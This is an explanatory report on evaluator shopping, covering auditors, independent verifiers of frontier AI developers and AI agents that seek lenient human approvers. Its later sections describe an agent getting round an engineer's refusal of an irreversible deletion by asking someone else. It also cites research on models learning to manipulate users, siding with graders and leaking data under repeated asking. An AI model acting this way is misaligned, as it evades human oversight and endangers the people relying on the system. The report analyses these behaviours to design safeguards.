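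### Could company auditors be assigned?

Company accounts are harder to recheck than pollution because no instrument can measure a company's true profit. The abandoned American plan to assign credit rating agencies faced a similar problem.

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects auditors' work using procedures set in advance. *Audit the Auditors* (2026) compares this approach with letting inspectors use their judgment. In its model, a fixed plan works only by deterring careless audits, while inspectors with more discretion can also respond to signs of trouble in a particular audit. The random rechecks in Gujarat were a fixed plan, so a regulator might catch more false reports by adding targeted checks.

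Greater independence could also have a drawback. *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* models an auditor who gives managers hints about which accounts would be acceptable. In this model, a more independent auditor may give managers less information. The result is theoretical and probably matters less for pollution auditors, whose main job is to take measurements.

Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in financial auditing might need to last more than a year, because auditors need time to learn a client's books. But longer assignments could bring back some of the leniency that assigning auditors is meant to prevent. *Outsider Oversight* points to strong evidence that familiarity with a client can lead auditors to favour it, though the evidence for requiring companies to change auditors regularly is more mixed.

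## Who evaluates frontier AI developers

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, at first relied on their own staff to look for dangerous behaviour. Some now also hire outsiders, much as companies hire auditors. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) names the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research among these evaluators, and also mentions Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm that Anthropic hired in 2023 to study whether its systems could speed up work on biological weapons.

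Developers chose these evaluators themselves, and they also have a lot of control over what outsiders learn. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) wrote that the public knew about the July 2026 hacking failures at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies had chosen to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them otherwise. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers or their models.

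### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark first proposed a system of this kind in 2019. Hadfield is an academic, and Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies it would cover. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, but that leaving the rules to industry lets companies make choices that belong to elected governments. Their system, which they call regulatory markets, would divide the work:

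1. Government sets the outcomes it wants. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a general principle.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. Government requires each AI company to hire a licensed regulator. The company chooses the regulator, pays it and can switch to another.
4. Government checks the results and can suspend or revoke a regulator's licence.

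Hadfield and Clark give biological weapons as an example for frontier models. A government expert group would license testing firms whose work gave high confidence that a model could not help terrorists make dangerous toxins. At first, the group would decide case by case what counted as high confidence, and it could add specific metrics later.

Competition is meant to attract investors and engineers who would develop better and cheaper tests. Regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because every licensed regulator would have to meet the government's standard. If licensing worked perfectly, shopping would do little harm, since even the most lenient regulator would be strict enough. So the case for regulatory markets depends heavily on whether government can recognise a regulator that is too lenient.

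Governments can judge regulators by outcomes more easily for car accidents than for catastrophes. Suppose three developers use a lax regulator, and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, ten times the chance under a strict regulator. After five years, there is an 86% chance that none has caused one. A government looking only at outcomes would probably see no difference between the lax regulator and the strict one. It would have to judge their methods instead, which takes technical expertise. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need more of this expertise than they have now.

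Hadfield and Clark also expect regulators to expose rivals who cheat, and they point out that government might have to watch only five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. That second advantage mostly disappears for frontier AI, which has few developers. They acknowledge that if only two or three companies develop a type of AI, it will be hard to sustain a competitive market of regulators. They cite as warnings the rating agencies before 2008 and Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed after years of underfunded government oversight.

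### Developers choosing and paying their judges

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the legal research institute LawAI, objects to IVOs mainly because developers would typically select and pay them, giving IVOs a financial reason to be lenient. The essay notes that Dean Ball, another advocate of private oversight, likens it to bank supervision. The comparison is also useful to critics, because American banks have been able to choose their supervisors and some have chosen lenient ones.

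The small number of developers makes the problem worse. An IVO with four clients paying equal fees would lose a quarter of its income if one left, about the share that New York's banking department lost when JPMorgan Chase changed its charter. The IVO would therefore have a reason to keep each client happy even if none had threatened to leave.

It is less clear whether AI developers already shop for evaluators. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) describes a risk of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding and most generous evaluators, but gives no example. LawAI's objection is also about incentives, not a known case. Evaluator shopping by AI developers is therefore a prediction, though it has good precedents in other industries.

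The lack of examples is only weak evidence that developers don't shop for lenient evaluators. If a developer held early talks with three evaluators and hired the least demanding, outsiders would probably see only the final report. The developer might also have an innocent reason for its choice, since evaluators offer different services. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes some firms that attack a system to find where it breaks, others that bring in experts such as doctors to judge its work, and others that supply software a company can use to run its own tests. Someone trying to detect shopping would need to know which evaluators a developer had approached, and ideally have several of them assess the same model.

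### How to pay a regulator to look hard

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study how government payments would affect a regulatory market. In the model, each regulator first decides whether to be strict or lax. In the main example, a strict regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and a lax one never does. Being strict costs the regulator 1 unit of profit.

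Two AI companies then race to build a new product. They can see how strict their regulator is before they decide whether to work safely. A company that skips safety works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, but has a 60% chance of a disaster that destroys its gains. If the regulator catches an unsafe company, it slows that company to half the speed of a safe one.

The paper's formulas give these payoffs for a company, leaving out a short-term income that doesn't affect the results:

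| Regulator | Company's choice | Payoff if its rival is safe | Payoff if its rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | Safe | 49 | −1 |
| Lax | Unsafe | 60 | 30 |
| Strict | Safe | 49 | 39 |
| Strict | Unsafe | 44 | 19 |

Under a lax regulator, each company does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, so both end up with 30 instead of the 49 each would have earned if both had been safe. Strict regulation solves the problem in this example by making safety the better choice for each company, but a regulator has no reason to pay for it unless someone covers the cost.

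Bova and colleagues compared two ways for government to do so. A bounty pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. What they call a vigilant incentive pays the regulator as a matter of course, but government takes the money back if it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2 units, the regulator's profits are:

| What companies do | Bounty, strict regulator | Bounty, lax regulator | Vigilant, strict regulator | Vigilant, lax regulator |
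|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always work safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never work safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Work safely only if the regulator is strict | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most, because companies in the model can adjust to their regulator. With a bounty, a strict regulator deters companies from working unsafely, so it catches nobody, collects no bounty, and loses what it spent on being strict. Raising the bounty doesn't help, because the government never pays it. With a vigilant incentive, the strict regulator earns 0.2 and the lax one earns nothing.

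The vigilant payment must cover the cost of strictness. If a lax regulator would catch each unsafe company with probability q, the payment must exceed 1 / (1 − q²) units. This threshold is 1 unit when a lax regulator catches nobody and about 1.33 units when it catches half. It rises with q because a lax regulator becomes more likely to catch both companies and keep its payment.

The researchers then simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that tended to copy whatever had worked for others. With bounties, regulators ended up lax and companies unsafe. Vigilant incentives made many regulators strict, but not all. This is partly because, as the top row of the table shows, a regulator can save money by relaxing once companies are used to working safely. Unsafe companies can then return. Very large payments would keep more regulators strict, but would also lead them to slow companies down when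 society would benefit from faster development.

Another drawback of bounties is that a regulator might exaggerate problems to get paid. Bova and colleagues warn that reputation systems could have the same effect if evaluators win future work by reporting many violations.

The model offers little direct evidence about shopping, because it matches companies with regulators instead of letting companies choose. But Bova and colleagues expect that in an open market, companies would pay more to regulators likely to judge them favourably. They also warn that if being first to market is valuable enough, companies' rewards to a friendly regulator could exceed anything government offers. Vigilant incentives work only if government can find unsafe behaviour that a regulator missed, so government needs something like the random rechecks in Gujarat.

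### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, a bipartisan US House bill from July 2026. It would require the largest frontier developers to retain an IVO licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The requirement would apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

The bill also requires a separate yearly audit of whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework. This audit covers somewhat smaller developers too. The IVO judges whether the framework and the developer's safeguards are good enough. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom compares independent verification to a crash test.

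Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would report at least every six months:

1. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, including any weaknesses it found and the fixes it recommends.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about them. The IVO then has 7 days to give an opinion on whether that is adequate.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.
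4. If the IVO later decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within 7 days. It has at most 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce to an imminent catastrophic risk.

Sending reports to the developer and the government at the same time would make it hard to hide a bad one. Before 2008, banks could get a rating agency's private opinion and then decline to hire it, but a developer that dismissed its IVO after a bad report could not stop the government from reading it. The rule doesn't cover conversations before a developer signs a contract, when it might ask several IVOs how they would approach the work. The bill's verification rules also neither limit how often a developer can change IVOs nor require it to explain a change. American public companies already have to disclose changes of auditor and recent disagreements with the old one, so Congress would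 have a model for such a rule.

Simultaneous reporting does not prevent catering either, because a lenient IVO would have little bad news to report. The bill addresses catering mainly through licensing. The Under Secretary must write rules on conflicts of interest and must revoke the licence of any IVO that loses its independence, departs from its approved methods or lets those methods become obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk, unless it showed that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and that the models failed because the developer did not make them.

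This last rule resembles a vigilant incentive, since an IVO that misses something loses its licence and the future income that comes with it. But the bill counts mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Without a catastrophe, it could be hard to prove that an IVO had misjudged that balance. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, which would help if a different IVO did it.

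Injured people would have little power to punish a lax IVO. The bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. An IVO would therefore have little to lose except its licence. Hadfield and Clark mention similar protection from liability when they describe how the rating agencies failed. There is still a reasonable argument for some protection, because few organisations would accept work that could bankrupt them after one honest mistake.

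### California and Connecticut

California does not require developers to hire an IVO. Its governor signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. As enacted, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The agency must consider several grounds for removal, including conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and poor cybersecurity.

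A developer that hires an IVO can pay it a reasonable market rate, but the payment cannot depend on the result. This stops the developer from paying more for a favorable assessment, but the IVO still has an incentive to be lenient, because a harsh assessment may lose it the next contract. Banks could similarly influence rating agencies without tying the fee for a completed rating to the grade.

SB 813 also doesn't require anyone to disclose an unfavourable assessment. IVOs must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, governance and funding, but they don't have to report what they found at particular companies. A developer could therefore commission several assessments and publicise the best one, unless its contracts or another law prevented it.

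It would gain less by doing so than under an earlier version of the bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's history, shows that lawmakers once planned to give certified developers a legal presumption that they had taken reasonable care. A person suing over harm would have had to overcome that presumption, however lenient the certifier was. Lawmakers dropped it. Under the law as signed, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant to a lawsuit but doesn't settle it, so a court can give less weight to an audit it considers soft. (LawAI's essay treats SB 813 as a failed bill with a liability shield, but the bill became law without one.)

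The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analysed a version that would also have let the public report misconduct by auditors. Complaints could help the state notice lax auditors, although insiders would usually be best placed to complain.

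Connecticut has gone further than California in one respect, with a pilot that, according to LawAI, lets a state department approve up to five IVOs. Certification by one of them would strengthen a company's defence in a lawsuit but would not protect it completely. The limit of five would make the IVOs easier to supervise, but a developer would need only one lenient IVO.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for independent verification of catastrophic risks, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. SB 813 might survive because it doesn't require developers to use an IVO.

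### Assigning evaluators to developers

Anthropic's framework comes closest to taking the choice of evaluator away from developers. It proposes that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning. Highly rated evaluators could then be randomly assigned to developers, especially when the stakes are high, and paid by an industry fund or the government. Random assignment and central payment were also the main features of the Gujarat experiment, where, together with rechecks, they made pollution audits much more honest.

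Rating evaluators on their reasoning also avoids the problem Bova and colleagues identified with rewarding evaluators for the number of violations they find. But an evaluator can reason well from poor tests, so ratings would be more reliable if someone also repeated a sample of each evaluator's work. Anthropic wants government to be able to run evaluations itself, which would make such checks possible.

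Evaluators under this proposal would publish their own reviews, and developers could generally stop them from revealing only confidential information. Anthropic suggests random assignment as an option, however, and its firm recommendation is that each developer regularly engage at least one qualified evaluator. The differences between the main schemes are easier to see side by side:

| | FRONTIER Act (bill) | California's SB 813 (law) | Anthropic's framework (proposal) |
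|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers use an outside evaluator? | The largest must | No | Yes, above a size threshold |
| Who picks it? | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer | The developer, or a random draw in high-stakes cases |
| Who pays? | The developer | The developer, but not by result | Possibly an industry fund or government |
| Who sees a bad report? | Government and developer at once, then the public in redacted form | No rule on disclosure | The public, apart from confidential details |
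| What happens to a lax evaluator? | It can lose its licence | It can lose its designation | It could get a low rating and no assignments |

Fathom, the leading advocate of IVOs, seems comfortable with such safeguards. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* presents Anthropic's framework, including the measures against shopping, as a move in the same direction as the draft federal bill. Evaluators assigned at random would still compete for good ratings, but developers could no longer reward the most agreeable one.

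Assigning evaluators at random could be difficult because so few are qualified. Each needs time to learn a developer's systems, and some may lack the skills to assess a particular risk. The draw could be limited to evaluators with the right expertise, but if only one or two qualified, developers could predict who would assess them and offer those evaluators other work.

### Letting outsiders test without seeing everything

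Developers can also weaken an evaluation by restricting access, and they can cite confidentiality as a respectable reason. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier developers, has tried to reduce this problem. It wants auditors to check companies' safety claims using non-public information.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AVERI's pilot test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and AVERI wanted to keep its test questions secret. The two sides approved the code that would run in a secure area of Google's hardware, and the encrypted weights and questions were then loaded there. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

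Secret questions prevent a developer from training a model to pass a particular test. The method could also make it practical for several evaluators to test the same model, which would show how much the evaluators differ. The method doesn't affect who chooses the evaluator, and Google had to agree to take part.

AVERI's funding shows how hard it is for an evaluator to be completely separate from the industry. Fortune (2026) reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, including donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company also contributed. Donations from individual employees give a developer much less influence than a contract it can cancel, but an evaluator should still disclose them.

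### Insurance instead of certification

LawAI's essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. Developers could still shop for the cheapest policy, but an insurer that won their business by underestimating a risk might have to pay for the damage, whereas an IVO that made the same mistake would keep its fee.

Insurers may also have a better reason than individual companies to invest in safety. In LawAI's example of fire insurance, making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, but the owner has no financial reason to consider that benefit. A company that insures the whole neighbourhood has a reason to consider it, because it pays for every house that burns.

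Trout (2024) designed a compulsory programme in which developers above a certain computing threshold would pay a fee for each training run. The fee would depend on the estimated risk, and Trout recommends computing power as the basis. Developers would have little room to shop for leniency, because a formula would set the fee. But under a formula based on computing power, careful and careless developers would pay the same for runs of equal size, so they would have less reason to improve their safeguards.

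Private insurers could also charge too little for risks whose losses might exceed their capital. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year. An insurer with $1 billion of capital can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 million a year, and it could profit on average from an annual premium of $5 million. Government would have to make sure that insurers could pay, and might have to cover the largest losses itself.

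American life insurers seem to have demanded more interest for the extra risk in privately rated bonds, but they also used the generous ratings to hold less capital. AI insurers might also look for lenient evaluators if their capital requirements depended on an outside evaluator's assessment.

Insurers also often lack the information they need. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers cannot see which models their customers run, how customers govern them or whether the safeguards they describe exist. The cyber insurance market took roughly 20 years to mature, and insurers still had no good way to verify customers' security. AI insurers would probably need evaluators as well, at least for frontier models.

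Insurance could still change who hires those evaluators. Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI after leading policy work at OpenAI, told Fortune that several mechanisms could encourage AI companies to accept independent audits, and the article mentions pressure from insurers and investors. An insurer that chose the evaluator would want to know about problems before setting the premium. A developer could look for an insurer with less demanding evaluators, but that insurer would have to cover losses from their mistakes, at least until its capital ran out.

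## AI agents that can ask any of several authorised people

AI developers also build agents, which are models that carry out tasks themselves using software tools. When a task needs a person's permission, the agent is the applicant.

Suppose a company's agent is moving customer records to a new database, and the last step is to delete an old table. The deletion is hard to undo, so the company requires approval from any one of five engineers. The agent asks Asha, who runs the billing system. She refuses, because she thinks billing still uses the table. The agent then asks Ben, who knows little about billing, and he approves within a minute. Ben had the authority to approve, and the agent broke no rule. But if Asha was right, the deletion leaves the company unable to bill its customers.

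The agent needs only one approval, and Ben never learns that Asha refused. The agent may have treated her refusal as an ordinary obstacle, without meaning to hide it, and asked Ben much as it would try a second server if the first one didn't respond.

### How an agent could learn to shop

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. If the score depends on finishing the task, and finishing requires approval, attempts in which the agent happens to ask a lenient approver will score better on average. Training would then strengthen whatever led the agent to that approver, even if the agent never reasoned about leniency.

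Training could teach an agent to favour the most lenient approver even when approvers differ only slightly. If half of all requests are good, the five approvers in the opening section each approve between 50% and 60% of requests. Suppose the agent starts by choosing at random, and each round of training adjusts an approver's share of requests in proportion to how often that approver says yes. The most lenient approver's share grows from 20% to 40% after 10 rounds, and to 73% after 30. Real training is messier, and may not include a choice of approvers at all.

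An agent's memory could have a similar effect without further training. Suppose an agent keeps notes between tasks and writes that Ben answers in a minute, while Asha takes half a day and asks for a plan to reverse the change. An agent that reads these notes later will sensibly ask Ben. It is choosing him for speed, but quick approvers may also be lenient. Utah judges took about twice as long to refuse a search warrant as to decide a typical application.

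Refusals can also get lost when several agents share a job. If one agent hands over unfinished work without mentioning that Asha said no, the next may ask Ben in good faith.

### Evidence from training on feedback

The evidence that AI agents would shop for approvers is indirect, because the closest experiments did not let an agent choose its approver. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Extra safety training and filtering by another model helped in some cases, but in others the manipulation became subtler.

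This is a fairly close analogy, because the models learned to behave differently depending on how each user was likely to respond. An agent that learned which engineer tends to say yes would be doing something similar. But the models could not choose their users, and the users were simulated.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. An approver whose yes completes a task resembles a grader in some ways, so an agent might learn to pursue the yes and care less about whether the change is safe. The analogy is loose because the experiment didn't test whom the model asked for permission.

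A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether an agent seeks out lenient approvers. Researchers could let it choose among simulated approvers with different records, then change which of them is lenient and see whether the agent sends its requests to the newly lenient one. They would have to keep the approvers equally fast and expert, and run the test both before and after training that rewards finished tasks.

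### Serving users with unequal authority

An agent also has to keep track of who has authority over what. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on a benchmark called Muses-Bench, which has three tasks:

1. **Following instructions.** Several users give instructions, some of which conflict. The model must decide which to accept, giving priority to users with more authority, and then carry them out.
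2. **Controlling access.** The model guards restricted information, such as salaries. It must help authorised users and refuse others, some of whom pressure it or falsely claim authorisation.
3. **Arranging meetings.** The model collects several people's availability and finds a time that suits everyone who must attend.

The table gives scores out of 100 for five of the models. The first column measures whether the model accepted the right instructions. A model scores lower if it accepts instructions it should refuse or refuses instructions it should accept.

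| Model | Accepts the right instructions | Carries them out | Protects information | Helps authorised users | Arranges a valid meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |

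The best models usually recognise whose instruction should take priority, but they still carry out instructions less accurately when users disagree. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy was 94.2% when users agreed and 86.8% when they didn't. For GLM-5.3, the best model overall, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 91.2%.

In one variation, Yang and colleagues gave the most authority to the person with the most junior job title, and told the models that authority came from owning the task. Three of the four models did just as well, but Claude-Sonnet-4.5's score fell by 6.7 percentage points, apparently because it still gave some weight to seniority. In the database example, an agent with that habit might let a senior engineer overrule Asha about her own billing system.

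In the access task the model is the approver, so the results matter to companies that let AI models grant permission. Models generally protected information less well as conversations went on, which suggests that repeated asking can work. Claude-Sonnet-5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, and Claude-Sonnet-4.5's fell from 98.6 in its first reply to 77.8 in its last. Some models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, barely changed. The effect of other people in the conversation also varied. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing when legitimate users were present, but leaked in 32% of cases when the person trying to get the information was the only user.

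The meeting task resembles collecting several approvals, since the model has to track who has agreed to what. One older model, Llama-3-70B, reported that everyone agreed although one participant had said the time was impossible. Success rose by 15 to 32 points in four models when a single organiser spoke for all the participants. If a change needs two approvals, having ordinary software count them would be safer than relying on the agent's account.

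These tests measure how well a model judges among competing instructions, and it could pass them all and still shop for an approver. The scenarios are also synthetic, though human raters found a sample of them mostly plausible.

### Taking the rule out of the model's hands

Telling a model who has authority does not reliably solve the problem. Yang and colleagues gave four models a verified list of each user's role and authority, and a procedure for resolving conflicts. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points for one model and fell by 5.8 for another, and the changes in the other two could have been due to chance.

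Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, enforced the rules with software around the model instead. Their system works in four steps:

1. Before calling the model, it looks up what each user is allowed to see.
2. It works out whose goals take priority and makes a plan for each user.
3. It runs the model separately for each user, so that one user's messages cannot influence the reply to another.
4. It checks each reply, blocks restricted information and sends back replies that break certain instructions.

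They tested four models on the first two Muses-Bench tasks. With the software, none leaked restricted information, and all helped authorised users more than before. Accuracy on conflicting instructions rose from 87% to 97% for a DeepSeek model and from 31% to 78% for the GPT model.

The software was almost bound to get a privacy score of 100%, because its final check looks for the same listed pieces of restricted text that the score counts as leaks. This would be a serious weakness if the aim were to stop a secret from leaking in paraphrase. It matters less for approvals, because software can check exactly whether a particular person approved a particular request. Fan and colleagues did not test approvals, but their approach looks well suited to a rule about who must approve a request.

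### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. It generally ranks human oversight above Claude's other priorities. If "appropriately sanctioned humans" act as a check on Claude, such as by telling it to stop, Claude should not undermine them. This does not mean that Claude should do whatever an individual user says.

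Asha's refusal would count as such a check if the company had given her the power to stop the deletion. But the company said only that any of five engineers could approve it. Her refusal might be a veto or might mean only that she hasn't approved the deletion, and even an agent that respects oversight could take it the second way. The company needs to specify whether one engineer's refusal is a veto.

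OpenAI's models follow a chain of command made up of OpenAI, developers and users, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. This ranking helps when a user contradicts a developer, but less so when two engineers with equal authority disagree.

An earlier edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), had a rule that fits the example better. An agent had to work within an agreed scope, and only the original user or developer could approve going beyond it. Any agents it delegated to had to keep to the same scope and obey requests to stop. Under this rule, an agent could not get around a refusal by asking a bystander. But if the developer had named all five engineers as approvers, Ben's approval might still have been enough.

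OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should use judgment where instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new edition updates its explanation of how to resolve conflicting instructions. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and considered the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

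He also found a new note that models should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. Asking Ben after Asha has refused could be an example, though again it depends on whether her refusal counts as a restriction. Another change moved the rule on limiting side effects to a level where users can override it. That rule called for special care with irreversible actions, so a company that wants the same care every time should probably build it into its own software.

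Both companies describe what they want, but training may not fully achieve it. Askell and colleagues accept that Claude might not always live up to the constitution.

### How agents differ from human applicants

A person who asks a second engineer after a refusal spends time and risks annoying the first. An agent loses almost nothing by asking again, but the engineers spend time on each extra review. If half of the requests are good and the approval rates are those in the opening section, an agent that asks up to five engineers and stops at the first approval takes up an average of 2.2 reviews per request.

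Companies can also run many copies of an agent, which makes approvers' habits easy to learn. It takes about 200 decisions from each of two approvers to tell with reasonable confidence that one approves 60% of requests and the other 50%. An employee who sent each approver ten requests a month would need 20 months to see that many decisions. Copies of an agent that together sent each approver 50 requests a day would need four days, if they pooled the results.

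Other differences favour the company. Agents don't pay their approvers, so engineers, unlike rating agencies before 2008, lose no fees by refusing. Engineers may still feel pressure to say yes if their manager wants the project finished, but the company can reduce that pressure.

Approvers may also stop paying attention. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an opinion piece by the software vendor Unless, reports Anthropic's figures for its coding agent, Claude Code. Users approved 97% of permission requests. Human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%. These users were approving their own agents' actions, which were often routine, so a separate engineer asked about a deletion might catch more. Even so, an agent whose reviewer passes 86% of dangerous requests would have little reason to look for a more lenient one.

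The company's biggest advantage is that it designs the whole process. According to lecture slides from UT Austin on authorisation, a system has an approval step only if someone builds one. Banks chose their rating agencies under rules that no single institution controlled, but a company can decide which engineer receives a request, record every answer and refuse to run the deletion without the required approval. It can also send similar requests to different engineers at random to see who is unusually lenient, which would give it better data than researchers studying judges and bank examiners have usually had.

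### Choosing a rule for the database change

We can compare approval rules by assuming, as in the opening section, that half of all requests are good and that each engineer independently approves 90% of good requests and 20% of bad ones.

| Approval rule | Good requests approved | Bad requests approved | Chance that an approved request is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five, and the agent can keep asking | over 99.9% | 67% | 60% |
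| Any two of five, and the agent can keep asking | over 99.9% | 26% | 79% |
| One assigned engineer | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| Two assigned engineers, who must both agree | 81% | 4% | 95% |

Requiring two approvals makes a big difference only if the agent can't replace an engineer who refuses. If it can ask all five, a bad request gets through whenever at least two of them approve it, which happens 26% of the time. So two approvals from engineers the agent chooses are slightly less reliable than one from an assigned engineer.

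Most of the harm comes from the extra attempts. If the five engineers each passed between 10% and 30% of bad requests, and the agent picked the two most lenient but had to accept their answers, an approved request would still be 92% likely to be good.

Two assigned engineers are less reliable if they share blind spots. If they in effect make a single judgment in 40% of cases, the chance that a request they both approve is good falls from the table's 95% to 89%. Inattention lowers that chance more. If each engineer approved 97% of good requests and 86% of bad ones, as the Claude Code figures roughly suggest, it would be only 56%. A company whose engineers approve almost everything would gain more by getting them to review requests properly, or by adding an automated check, than by requiring a second engineer's approval.

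Making refusals final also stops repeated attempts. But if the agent can still choose to ask the most lenient engineer first, an approved request is only as likely to be good as that engineer's approvals are, which is 75%. Final refusals therefore work best when the agent is assigned an approver.

They also need an exception for improved requests. If the agent shows that billing no longer uses the table, it should be able to ask Asha again, with her earlier refusal and the new evidence attached. The company would have to tie the refusal to the table and the action, so that a reworded request doesn't count as a new one. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, similarly recommends limiting standing approvals to a specific command, set of parameters or resource.

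A company might also allow one appeal to a second assigned engineer, who can see the refusal, much as ethics boards would have under the proposed disclosure rule. Suppose this makes the second engineer more careful, and they approve 80% of the good requests that reach them and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 good requests and 100 bad ones, the appeal leads to the approval of 8 more good requests and 8 more bad ones. That isn't worthwhile for deleting customer data, but it may be for changes that are easy to reverse.

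The best single approver for the deletion is probably Asha, because she knows what the billing system needs and will have to deal with the consequences if it fails. If her knowledge meant she approved only 5% of bad requests and still approved 90% of good ones, her approval alone would be 95% reliable, the same as approval from two ordinary engineers. But she might be too cautious, since she gains little from the new database and gets the blame if billing breaks. The agent should not decide which systems a change affects. Software can look that up in a record of which systems use which tables, although the record has to be accurate.

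### What stricter approval costs

The most obvious drawback of assigning an approver is delay when that person is away. If each of the five engineers is available 80% of the time, at least one is almost always available, but an assigned engineer is unavailable 20% of the time. Two assigned engineers are both available only 64% of the time.

Adding a fixed backup to a single assigned approver raises availability to 96%. The software should switch to the backup only when the first engineer hasn't answered within a set time, not because the first engineer refused. It should also keep the same approver for a request once the agent has submitted it. Otherwise the agent could gain by waiting, as some police officers in Utah did when they held back a warrant application until another judge came on duty. If nobody answers, AWS recommends a safe fallback, which usually means blocking the action.

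If the company picks engineers purely by rota, the request may go to someone who designs web pages and has no idea whether deleting the table is safe. That engineer will either refuse out of caution or approve without understanding the request. The company can limit the rota to people who know the system, but that may leave only one or two names. The approver is then predictable, though this is less of a problem if the agent has no say in who it is.

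An assigned approver also makes the company depend on one person's judgment. Asha will sometimes refuse a good change, and under a strict rule it then stays blocked. In the table, one assigned engineer wrongly refuses 10% of good requests, and requiring two engineers to approve raises this to 19%. The best argument for letting the agent ask other engineers is that nearly all of these requests would then be approved.

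How much this matters depends on how many requests are bad. Half is far too high an estimate for most agents doing routine work. If 99% of requests are good, about one approved change in 150 is bad when the agent can keep asking all five engineers. The rate falls to about one in 450 with one assigned engineer, and to about one in 2,000 when two must both approve. A company might accept one in 150 for changes it can reverse in a minute, since the stricter rules would block many more good changes than bad ones. It probably shouldn't accept that rate for deleting customer records.

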